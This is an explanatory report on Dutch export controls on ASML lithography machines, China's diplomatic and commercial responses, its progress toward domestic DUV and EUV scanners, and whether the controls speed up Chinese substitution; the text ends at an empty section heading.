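# China's response to Dutch lithography controls and the argument that controls speed up Chinese substitution

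## What did the Netherlands restrict, and how did Beijing and Chinese chipmakers respond?

ASML, a Dutch company in Veldhoven, makes machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and no other company sells the most advanced kind. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under pressure from the United States, has limited which of these machines ASML may ship to China. Chinese officials have protested, Chinese chipmakers have bought unusually large numbers of the machines they can still get, and the Chinese state has funded work on Chinese-made machines. The dispute matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the most advanced AI chips depend on ASML's machines. Governments that wanted to enforce rules on AI through the supply of chips, an approach called compute governance, would rely on that dependence. Critics of the Dutch and American controls argue that each new restriction gives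 China a stronger reason to end its dependence on ASML.

### What the machines do

A lithography machine, or scanner, projects the pattern of one chip layer onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Chemical processing turns the exposed pattern into physical structures, and the factory repeats the cycle layer upon layer until the chip is complete. How fine a pattern the machine can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion, whose terms ASML (2023) explains in its annual report for that year:

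CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print, and λ is the wavelength of its light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses onto the wafer. The factor k1 covers the other effects of the optics and the process. To print smaller features, a chipmaker needs a shorter wavelength, a larger NA or a lower k1.

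Deep ultraviolet lithography (DUV) is the older technology, and factories still use it for most chip layers. ASML's DUV machines use light of 365, 248 or 193 nanometres. In a dry DUV machine, air fills the gap between the last lens and the wafer, and in air the aperture cannot exceed 1. An immersion DUV machine holds a thin film of water in that gap, which bends light more than air does and allows an aperture of about 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) shortens the wavelength to 13.5 nanometres, using light from a tin plasma. The standard EUV machine has an aperture of only 0.33, which offsets part of the gain from the shorter wavelength. Wavelength divided by aperture (λ/NA) is still about 41 nanometres for EUV, compared with 143 for immersion DUV, so at the same k1 an EUV machine prints features about three and a half times smaller.

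For a single exposure of evenly spaced lines, k1 cannot fall below 0.25, which limits an immersion machine to lines roughly 36 nanometres wide. The "7-nanometre" in the name of a chip generation is a label, and no feature on the chip has to measure 7 nanometres. Chipmakers get past the limit with multiple patterning, in which they split a dense layer into two or more sparser patterns that the machine can print, then expose them one after another so that the second set of lines falls between the first. Each added exposure takes more machine time and requires more accurate overlay, the alignment of one printed pattern with the one beneath it. ASML explains that a misplaced edge can cause short circuits and, in the worst case, ruin the chip. The yield, or share of working chips per wafer, therefore tends to fall.

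The best-known product of this method is the chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 smartphone. Analysts who spoke to The Wire China (2024) thought Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, had probably made the 7-nanometre chip by exposing it several times on DUV machines. They called the process costly and slow, but it worked, which is why later restrictions covered older and older DUV models.

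ASML (2025) reported selling 418 lithography machines in 2024. The 44 EUV machines brought in 38% of system sales and the 129 immersion DUV machines 44%, or about €190 million and €74 million per machine. ASML earned another €6.5 billion that year from machines already running in customers' factories, which need spare parts, software and visits from engineers. The Dutch government could therefore restrict servicing as well as new sales. Marc Hijink, who wrote a book on ASML, told The Wire China that withdrawing service would be "like pulling the plug" and that The Hague had always hesitated because it would mean breaking contracts. As of mid-2024, ASML was still servicing the advanced DUV machines that Chinese firms had bought before the rules changed.

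### The rules and Beijing's answers

The first Dutch restriction covered only EUV machines, which ASML needed a licence to sell to China from 2019. The licensing requirement effectively halted those sales, according to *The European front of the war over microchips*, an analysis by the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw. ASML could still sell DUV machines to China.

In October 2022 the United States cut China off from American tools for making advanced chips, then lobbied its allies to follow. OSW argues that Washington needed them because Chinese firms could otherwise have used Dutch and Japanese machines to narrow the gap over several years. In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the government would extend its controls to DUV lithography. The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that "an individual country", meaning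 the United States, was abusing national security to "deprive China of its right to development". She accused the Netherlands of interfering in normal trade and said that China had complained to the Dutch side (Associated Press, *China criticizes Dutch plan to curb access to chip tools*, Local 10, 2023).

The Dutch government published the regulation on 30 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. It required ASML to apply for a licence to ship the NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i, NXT:2100i and any later immersion machine, though ASML could keep shipping them until the end of the year. A visit to The Hague in May by China's vice president, Han Zheng, and a meeting of the two foreign ministers in Beijing had produced no breakthrough. After the announcement, the Chinese embassy and then the commerce ministry called on the Dutch to protect their own companies' interests. OSW quotes their warning that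 Washington was "sacrificing the interests of its allies".

One older immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, remained outside the Dutch rule. OSW expected in 2023 that Chinese factories could not use this machine to make chips more advanced than 28 nanometres on a commercial scale. SMIC's 7-nanometre production undercut that forecast almost at once. Washington closed the gap with its own rule, published on 17 October 2023, which restricted shipments of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to a limited number of advanced Chinese factories. The rule covered these Dutch machines because they contain some American components. Several Dutch members of parliament asked their trade minister whether the United States had any right to regulate a Dutch export.

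On 1 January 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had withdrawn part of a licence for shipping NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines in 2023. The company said the decision affected a small number of customers in China and would not materially change its results. The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin urged the Netherlands to "respect market principles and the law" and to protect both countries' companies, according to Daily Sabah's *Beijing criticizes Dutch govt move to block ASML exports to China* (2024). Later that month, Malay Mail (2024) attributed a harsher description of the export restrictions, "technological terrorism", to China without naming a speaker.

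In September 2024 the Dutch government brought ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines under its own licensing. This moved the decision from Washington to The Hague without changing which machines could go to China. It also spared ASML from dealing with two authorities and addressed the complaint about sovereignty. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said that technical developments had increased the security risks and that she was acting "for our safety". China's commerce ministry said that the United States had continued to "coerce certain countries" into tightening controls to keep its global hegemony, according to Silicon UK's *China Says New Dutch Chip Export Rules Result Of ‘Coercion’*. The state broadcaster CGTN (2024) also reported the ministry's complaint that the Dutch had gone ahead after several rounds of talks, and its appeal to the shared interests of the two countries and their companies.

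Chinese officials have made much the same case throughout: Washington is forcing the Dutch, the controls violate normal commerce, and the Netherlands is hurting its own industry. The charge of American pressure is largely accurate, since Washington lobbied for the 2023 rule and imposed the October one unilaterally. But The Hague may also have had its own reasons. The Dutch intelligence services had identified China as the biggest threat to the country's technological position, and OSW lists espionage cases at ASML going back to 2015. The appeal to normal commerce is weaker because Beijing also restricts exports on national security grounds. The argument about harm to Dutch industry had real support in the Netherlands, where the government committed €2.5 billion in March 2024 to the chip industry around ASML's home region, hoping to keep the company in the country.

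### Did China retaliate?

China's licensing of gallium and germanium exports is the only material countermeasure that analysts connect with the Dutch rules. Both elements are used in semiconductors, and OSW puts China's share of world trade at around 80% for gallium and 60% for germanium. Beijing announced the licensing on 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its regulation and in the same month that Japan's equivalent took effect. OSW interprets it as a response to the two countries joining the American controls. Chinese officials cited national security.

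The timing partly supports OSW's reading. But the licensing covered exports to every country, and the United States led the coalition, so the measure looks more like a warning to the whole group than a reply to the Dutch government. China went further against the United States, opening a dispute at the World Trade Organization and barring purchases from the American memory-chip maker Micron. OSW says China treated the Dutch more gently because Chinese companies still needed Dutch machines. The companies' behavior in 2023 and 2024 supports this explanation.

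### The buying surge

In January 2023 ASML expected to sell China about €2.2 billion (US$2.36 billion) of equipment that year, roughly the same as in 2022. By the end of July China had already imported US$2.58 billion of Dutch lithography machines, nearly all from ASML. *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged* (Shen, 2023) cites the consultancy JW Insights for this figure, which is based on Chinese customs data. Imports over the seven months were 64.8% higher than a year before, and July's imports were nearly eight times as high. Imports kept rising after the Dutch rule took effect, and in November their value was up 1,050% on the year, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Evertiq, an electronics trade site.

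ASML's accounts give a fuller series. The table shows China's share of the company's system sales, which exclude servicing and upgrades. The 2023 quarterly figures come from TrendForce and Counterpoint Research, those for the first half of 2024 from South China Morning Post's *Chip equipment giant ASML misses orders forecast* (2024) and Asia Financial (2024), and the rest from ASML.

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Full year |
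|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8% | 24% | 46% | 39% | 29% |
| 2024 | 49% | nearly half | 47% | 27% | 41% |

China's share of ASML's 2023 sales is reported as both 29% and 26.3%, and both figures are correct. The 29% is China's share of net system sales, which were €21.9 billion, so Chinese customers bought about €6.4 billion of machines. The 26.3%, which T0@st, a news editor at the hardware site TechPowerUp, quotes from ASML's annual report, is China's share of total net sales. These were €27.6 billion including servicing and upgrades, which puts China's share at about €7.2 billion. The difference, somewhat under €1 billion, should be roughly what Chinese customers spent on maintaining and upgrading machines they already had. News reports often describe the 29% as a share of "sales" or "revenue" without specifying that it covers only systems. The 2024 figures also use different bases,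 with Caixin Global (2026) giving 36% of revenue and ASML giving 41% of system sales.

China's purchases of ASML machines rose from about €2.2 billion in 2022 to €6.4 billion in 2023 and €8.9 billion in 2024, as calculated from ASML's percentages and totals. China's share of ASML's sales can mislead, because it also rises when other customers buy less. Taiwan's purchases, for example, fell from about €6.6 billion to €2.4 billion in 2024. China's record 49% share in early 2024 came in a weak quarter and amounted to about €2 billion, while its 47% share in the third quarter amounted to €2.8 billion.

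JW Insights said that Chinese firms were stockpiling to keep production going after September 2023. In the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, economist Sander Tordoir drew the same conclusion from trade statistics, describing a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, gave a different explanation on the third-quarter call, saying that most of that quarter's deliveries filled purchase orders from 2021 or 2022, according to a transcript from Alpha Spread (2023). ASML had been filling less than half of its Chinese orders because it did not have enough machines. When customers elsewhere postponed deliveries, some because their factories were not ready, it sent the machines to China instead.

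The two accounts are compatible. ASML's plausibly explains why the machines arrived in 2023, since the company could hardly have tripled deliveries to China in a single year without capacity that other customers had given up. It does not explain why Chinese customers had ordered so much. According to TrendForce, Dassen later traced the strong Chinese sales of 2023 to orders from the end of 2022. Washington had already imposed its October controls by then, so a chipmaker who feared that the Dutch would follow had good reason to order early. ASML also had an interest in describing the surge as an old backlog, which would look better to Washington than customers rushing to buy before new controls. On this evidence, the backlog explains much of the timing, and fear of further controls probably explains part of the demand, though nobody outside the companies can say how much.

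A rush for the newly restricted models cannot explain ASML's 2024 sales to China. Dassen said that January that ASML expected no licences for the NXT:2000i and higher models, and none for the 1970i and 1980i at certain advanced Chinese factories, according to Global Times' *US export curbs to affect 10-15% of 2024 sales in Chinese market* (2024). The company estimated that this would affect 10–15% of its China sales. Sales to China then rose by about 40%. They were largely of machines for making older generations of chips, used in cars, refrigerators and industrial equipment, where Chinese firms were expanding with state subsidies. OSW counted plans for 26 new factories for such chips by 2026. ASML also described the Chinese demand as being for "mid-critical and mature" production. That was the customers' declared purpose, but the machines were not technically limited to it, as SMIC had shown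 with multiple patterning.

### After the surge

ASML has predicted more than once that its sales to China would decline. It forecast that China's share of sales would be around 25% in 2025, but the result was 33%, which Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* identifies as a share of net system sales. ASML acknowledged in its annual report that its Chinese DUV business had been stronger than it expected. Caixin Global's *ASML Warns Two-Year China Sales Surge Is Coming to an End* (2025) reported that chief executive Christophe Fouquet said in October 2025 that sales to China would fall to a "more reasonable" level in 2026.

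China's share of ASML's sales did fall. It went from 36% of system sales in the last quarter of 2025 to 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Takshashila Institution's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026). The share then dropped to 14% before recovering to 23% in the third quarter, when sales to China more than doubled from the quarter before, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *ASML對陸設備銷售暴增109％ 美國加碼出口管制難阻中國半導體擴產* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of total net sales for the whole of 2026. But demand for AI chips has increased that total, which ASML now expects to reach at least €44 billion. A fifth of €44 billion is nearly €9 billion, which is less than China spent in 2024 but more than it spent in 2023.

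In October 2026 ASML's finance chief, Dassen, warned that the MATCH Act, an American bill that would press allies to stop selling and servicing immersion DUV machines in China, would speed up Chinese development of competing technology. The state newspaper Global Times reported the remark the next day in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), alongside Chinese experts' view that American pressure had put the company in a strategic dilemma. China's commerce ministry had made the same argument from Dutch commercial interest in 2023, and Chinese critics of the controls can now cite ASML's finance chief in support of it.

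## How close is China to making its own lithography machines?

Chinese companies have begun building immersion DUV machines in small numbers, and a government project has a prototype that generates EUV light. Neither had replaced ASML's machines in volume production by late 2026. The companies publish very little, so most of what outsiders know about their progress comes from anonymous sources.

### Immersion DUV

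Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) is China's oldest lithography company, and its simplest machines have sold well. AMIES, the spin-off that took over SMEE's 365-nanometre machines, claimed to have at least 500 of them installed by the end of 2025, according to Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines productivity wins markets*.

SMEE has taken much longer to develop an immersion machine. It designed its SSA800 for the 28-nanometre generation of chips, and in December 2023 one of its shareholders announced that the machine was ready, then withdrew the announcement. TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips, noted that comments about the machine also disappeared from the messaging service WeChat, and suspected censorship. More than two years later, at a trade fair in 2026, SMEE said customers were in the final stage of validating its 28-nanometre immersion machine, according to a Chinese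 financial website cited in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026).

The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a prototype lithography machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025), which names the Shenzhen toolmaker SiCarrier as a Yuliangsheng shareholder. The prototype should be able to make 28-nanometre chips with single exposures and 7-nanometre chips with multiple patterning, according to heise online's *7 nanometers*. SMIC could already make both on ASML's machines, so the benefit would be less reliance on ASML. Reuters describes SiCarrier as Huawei-backed and the Financial Times has reported close technical and business ties between the two companies, but Huawei denies any affiliation,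 according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*.

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Two days later, a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Corporate records show that Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan, or about US$1 billion. Its two shareholders, Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust, are both state-owned. Corporate and recruitment records list Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same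 address.

The other details come from anonymous sources. One person told Reuters that production had begun and that Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. That person also said the machine needed more testing and was still far from matching ASML's. Two people told The Information that the first machines would go to SMIC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT. Both outlets called this mass production, but the term is too strong for five machines. ASML sold 129 immersion machines in 2024.

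Reports since then conflict. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines, but a day earlier Reuters had described delivery as still to come. In September, the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng would build 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026. The higher number could reflect faster progress or include prototypes that the earlier plan left out. The two companies share an address and apparently staff, so adding the 12 machines to the five would probably count some twice.

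The September report also said that SMIC had bought some of the machines and was testing them, and that Huawei was testing them on its own production lines. TrendForce notes that the tests involved simpler chips than the AI chips the developers ultimately have in mind. SMIC still relied on ASML for production. None of the companies has published yields or other test results.

These machines also appear to rely on foreign parts. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The Financial Times' sources suggested that the lenses could have come through China's second-hand market. If so, the number of old machines reaching that market limits how many new ones Yuliangsheng can build with them. Huawei has invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics, and Beijing RSLaser, which develops DUV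 light sources, to fill the two largest gaps. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, described Huawei's role to the Financial Times as "project management". Stanciuc points out that nobody before Huawei had enough money and influence to make a chip factory commit to an unproven Chinese machine.

### The EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built an EUV prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen (Potkin, *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*). The report relies mainly on two people with knowledge of the project, who said that former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the company's machines and completed the prototype in early 2025. It generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The team enlarged the prototype to get more power, and it fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's most advanced machines are about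 the size of a school bus.

The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state research institutes with thousands of engineers. Government policy documents show that since 2019 China has offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan (US$420,000 to US$700,000). One recruit was Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, whose team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Potkin's sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

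They also said that the project salvages components from older ASML machines, buys second-hand parts, sometimes through intermediary companies that hide the buyer, and uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts from DUV and EUV machines while a camera films each desk. This is a sensible way to learn how the machines work, but it is weak evidence that Chinese suppliers can make the parts. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on about 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026).

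The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first working EUV prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips in 2019. At that pace, China's prototype, completed in early 2025, would lead to commercial chips in 2043. China should need less time than that, since its engineers know that ASML's design works and some of them helped build it. But the Chinese project cannot buy the world's best optics from Zeiss, as ASML could throughout those 18 years.

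WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed on the record in October 2026 that China is developing EUV lithography. His statement supports Reuters's reporting that the effort exists, but not its reporting on performance. The same month, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up with roots in a Tsinghua University plasma laboratory, showed a prototype EUV light source. It claimed that 90% of the components were Chinese and that it could commercialise the source in three to five years.

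Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with an EUV machine that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source ever confirmed it. Some Chinese researchers want to avoid ASML's design altogether. A Tsinghua proposal, still an academic project, would produce EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres in circumference. A Chinese machine called Xizhi draws circuits directly with a beam of electrons. It is useful for research and for making masks, the templates that hold a chip's pattern, but CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that drawing point by point is far too slow for volume production.

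In June 2026, suspicions surfaced in the United States that a complete ASML EUV machine had reached China, which ASML denied. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that the story was ridiculed. Six months earlier, ASML had told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. That could be true even if ASML had lost track of a machine sold elsewhere, but no public evidence shows that this happened. Even if a machine had reached China, it would be more useful for copying than for making chips without ASML's engineers.

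### Why a working machine is not yet a substitute

A chip factory needs a machine that prints accurately and quickly for years. Chinese machines fall furthest short in light-source power, optics, overlay, throughput and reliability.

Langdao Silex's prototype EUV light source produces just over 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. In 2017 ASML demonstrated a source of about 250 watts, enough for its machine to expose 125 wafers an hour. A weaker source has to shine on each wafer for longer, so 15 watts would allow only about ten wafers an hour if the rest of the machine were identical. Power and long-term stability remain the main engineering problems, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026).

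The optics make the power problem worse. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to guide it with mirrors, and even an excellent mirror reflects only about 70% of it. After ten mirrors, about 3% of the light is left (0.7¹⁰). If each mirror reflected 65%, only about 1.3% would be left, and the machine would work at less than half the speed. Potkin's sources said optics were the main reason the Shenzhen prototype lags behind ASML's machines. A research institute in Changchun integrated EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need considerable refinement.

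Overlay matters most for the DUV machines, because an error that would be harmless at 28 nanometres can ruin a 7-nanometre chip made with multiple patterning. A machine that passes its tests at 28 nanometres may therefore still be unable to make 7-nanometre chips at an acceptable yield. As a rough guide to the standard, the American rule of October 2023 covers machines with an overlay of 2.4 nanometres or better, including the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Aishengna has disclosed nothing about its machine, so outsiders can't tell how it compares.

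ASML rates the NXT:1980Di at 275 wafers an hour, and speed matters more when chips need multiple patterning. A slow machine can be uneconomical even at a very low price, because the factory must still pay for floor space, staff and materials. TechInsights estimated that to match the running costs of an equivalent ASML machine, SMEE would have to sell the SSA800 for a small fraction of that machine's price. If you count only working chips, the competitive price would be a tenth of that. These are one analyst's rough estimates for a machine that no outsider had tested.

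Reliability takes the longest to prove. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said it was very difficult to build immersion machines that are commercially viable and can run around the clock all year, according to Liu (2026) in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*. After The Information's report sent ASML's shares down, JP Morgan analysts wrote that a handful of machines is little evidence of yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. Chipmakers also need materials to match the machines, and Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating used in immersion lithography, according to James (2026) in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

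### How many machines would China have to replace?

A pseudonymous engineer has estimated that Chinese factories have about 350 immersion scanners. ASML's China head said in 2023 that the company had almost 1,400 machines in the country, according to TMTPost (2023), but that number covers every type of machine, so it doesn't show how many are immersion scanners. Reports the same year that ASML would install 600 DUV machines in China came from a mistranslation. ASML clarified in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) that 600 a year was its target for worldwide capacity.

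A better starting point is the roughly 180 DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024, a figure Low and colleagues take from a US House of Representatives committee. They do not say that all of these were immersion machines, but ASML's accounts suggest they were. Immersion machines made up about 71% of the company's 2024 system sales outside EUV, at roughly €74 million each. Chinese customers spent about €17.5 billion on ASML systems from 2022 to 2024. If they bought the same mix as other customers, that paid for about 170 immersion machines and many dry ones.

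China's 33% share of ASML's system sales in 2025 would add about 70 more machines, assuming the total was no lower than in 2024. That makes around 250 by the end of 2025, not counting machines from before 2021, deliveries in 2026 and any from Nikon. The engineer's figure of 350 is plausible, and the true number is probably between 250 and 400.

The time needed to replace them is the size of the fleet divided by yearly production and by the productivity of a Chinese machine relative to an ASML one:

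T = N / (r × p)

Replacing 350 machines with 20 new Chinese ones a year would take 17.5 years if each new machine produced as many good wafers as the one it replaced. If it produced half as many, replacement would take 35 years. A fleet of 250 would take 12.5 years to replace at equal productivity.

Production will not stay at 20 a year if the machines work. If it rose by 20 every year, to 40 and then 60, Chinese companies would have built 420 machines after six years. The calculation that assumes 20 a year is therefore a poor forecast, but it shows how small the current plans are. By the same estimate from ASML's accounts, China bought about 85 ASML immersion machines in 2024 alone, more than four times what Aishengna hopes to make in 2027. Chinese chipmakers also do not need to replace everything at once. The memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC have reportedly bought enough ASML machines to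 keep expanding for some years, according to Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*.

### What the forecasts say

Forecasts of Chinese lithography differ by more than a decade, partly because they refer to different achievements. UBS analyst François-Xavier Bouvignies told clients in a note that Chinese toolmakers "seem to be at a similar stage to ASML in 2004". The Tom's Hardware headline *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* applies this comparison to EUV, but the article is about lithography machines in general. According to the article's forecast, Chinese companies will mass-produce immersion machines, and chipmakers will begin using them, within two to five years.

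Low and colleagues use ASML's development times as a baseline to estimate when Chinese machines will reach large-scale commercial use. They acknowledge that this method is limited because ASML is the only company that has ever commercialised EUV. South Korean specialists who spoke to Jo (2026) for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* were more sceptical, and doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

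| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target, from Potkin's sources | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, from Potkin | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, cited by Low and colleagues | Fully Chinese DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines | by 2030 |
| Tom's Hardware | Immersion DUV in mass production and early use | 2028–2031 |
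| Low and colleagues | 7-nanometre-capable DUV in large-scale commercial use | mid-2030s |
| Low and colleagues | EUV in large-scale commercial use | late 2030s |
| Specialists who spoke to Jo | A viable EUV machine | after 2036 |

Most of these forecasts are compatible. The Shenzhen team could print a working chip in 2030 and still need most of the following decade to make the machine fast and reliable enough for a factory. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV for commercial production until 2019. The interval should be shorter for immersion DUV, because the technology is older and SMIC is already testing the machines. Chinese machines could be making 28-nanometre chips in volume in the early 2030s, but 7-nanometre production on such machines will probably take longer.

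## Do the controls speed up China's substitution?

The controls, and the fear of more, have made Chinese officials and chipmakers more eager to replace foreign machines. It is much less clear that they will get working replacements sooner, because the controls also deny Chinese toolmakers foreign parts, expertise and machines to copy. The balance between these two effects differs for bans on EUV machines, bans on new immersion DUV machines and an end to servicing machines already in China.

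### The case for acceleration

While ASML keeps delivering, a Chinese chip factory has little reason to try a domestic lithography machine that is slower and less reliable. A ban, or the fear of one, gives it a reason, since a poor machine is better than none. The factory's order brings the toolmaker revenue and data from real production, which the toolmaker's engineers need to find out what goes wrong over thousands of wafers. The state, alarmed by its dependence on foreigners, adds money. The next machine is better, more factories can use it, and at some point they would choose it even if ASML could return.

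Access to a factory is probably the most valuable part of this. Liu reports that the consultant Paul Triolo distinguishes between delivering a machine and qualifying it for continuous commercial production. A toolmaker cannot qualify a machine without a chipmaker's cooperation.

There is good evidence that fear of controls changes what chipmakers do. The memory-chip maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant American control applied to it. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full-time, and YMTC formed new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the campaign in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* and attributes it to fear of future controls. In 2018, Washington had restricted chip sales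 to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which China's leaders treated as a turning point.

The best-known recent advocate of the argument is ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, who used it against the MATCH Act in October 2026. Neither Zhang nor Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports an estimate from him of how much time China would save. Pascoe (2026), in *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*, reports that the analysts think the bill could leave ASML's revenue 10% below projections and its earnings per share about 12% lower. With that much money at stake, ASML would oppose the bill whether or not it helped Chinese toolmakers, so Dassen's statement is weak evidence on its own.

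Zhang also quotes two Chinese commentators. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance, expects Chinese lithography machines to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. The industry analyst Ma Jihua says American restrictions have not stopped Chinese companies from replacing foreign equipment. Neither claim shows that the controls sped up substitution, because China might have made more progress without them. Both men were speaking to a state newspaper, which has an interest in portraying the controls as futile.

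### China's policy before the controls

Beijing decided to replace foreign chipmaking equipment long before anyone restricted it. A 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. Under a September 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025, the government's industrial policy, Chinese companies were to supply half of the country's 90-nanometre lithography machines before 2020, produce immersion DUV machines before 2025 and produce EUV machines before 2030. The roadmap appeared more than two years before the ZTE restrictions and almost four years before the Netherlands stopped EUV sales.

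Allen also points to state funding. The "Big Fund", a state investment fund for semiconductors, took a stake in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015, and another toolmaker, Naura, received US$1.3 billion in state support in 2021. The Naura example is weaker because Washington had already restricted sales to ZTE and SMIC by then, so the money could partly have been a response to those restrictions.

Chinese lithography is behind the schedule set in the 2015 roadmap. Aishengna reportedly started producing immersion machines in 2026, at least a year and a half after the deadline. People close to the EUV project expect its first working chips around 2030, but the roadmap called for domestic production of EUV machines by then. If the controls had greatly sped up development, you would expect China to be ahead of a plan it made without them. This is only a rough check, because the plan may never have been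 realistic and the delay could have been even longer without the controls.

Allen's market data cover all chipmaking equipment. In 2023 Chinese companies supplied 3.2% of the world's equipment by value and 9.6% of what customers in China bought, although the research firm Bernstein puts their share in China at 15%. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly from 2015, then somewhat more slowly after 2021. Their revenue growth also slowed. If the controls had caused a boom, growth should have sped up instead.

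Allen offers two explanations for the slowdown. The first is that the controls of 2018 to 2020 increased Chinese interest in domestic equipment without cutting off foreign help, while those of 2022 and 2023 cut off much of that help when interest was already near its maximum. Allen says the data cannot prove this. The second is that Chinese companies stockpiled foreign machines, which temporarily reduced their need for domestic ones. In that case, the threat of controls delayed some substitution. The slowdown may also have happened because growth rates usually fall as companies get bigger.

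The eight companies do not include SMEE or Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, two of the organisations most involved in building Chinese lithography machines, because neither publishes the data. Allen was also writing in late 2024, before reports of Aishengna's machines appeared. His study is good evidence that the controls did not cause a general boom, but it cannot rule out an acceleration in lithography.

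### What the controls withhold

Supporters of the controls reply that selling to China also helps Chinese competitors. The United States placed no export controls on equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment. In electric cars, Tesla trained Chinese suppliers for its Shanghai factory, and those suppliers then sold to Tesla's competitors. The factory now gets more than 95% of its parts locally, according to a Chinese state-run newspaper that Allen quotes.

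Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers could help Chinese chipmakers with planning, installation and troubleshooting at advanced factories. Industry sources told CSIS that they sometimes also did contract research on advanced chip processes. Chinese toolmakers could generally buy American components and hire American experts. The 2022 rules made much of this illegal. Chinese toolmakers may now have more customers but also need longer to build their machines.

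Allen argues by analogy that if the United States offered to sell China unlimited nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and go on funding its own shipyards. He concludes that no change in American policy would persuade Beijing to give up on domestic chipmaking equipment. The analogy fits the government better than it fits chipmakers. Unlike a navy, which does what the state wants, a chip company that can buy from ASML has commercial reasons to avoid an unproven Chinese machine. The acceleration argument is mainly about those companies, and YMTC's behaviour shows that American policy can change their decisions.

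### The missing comparison

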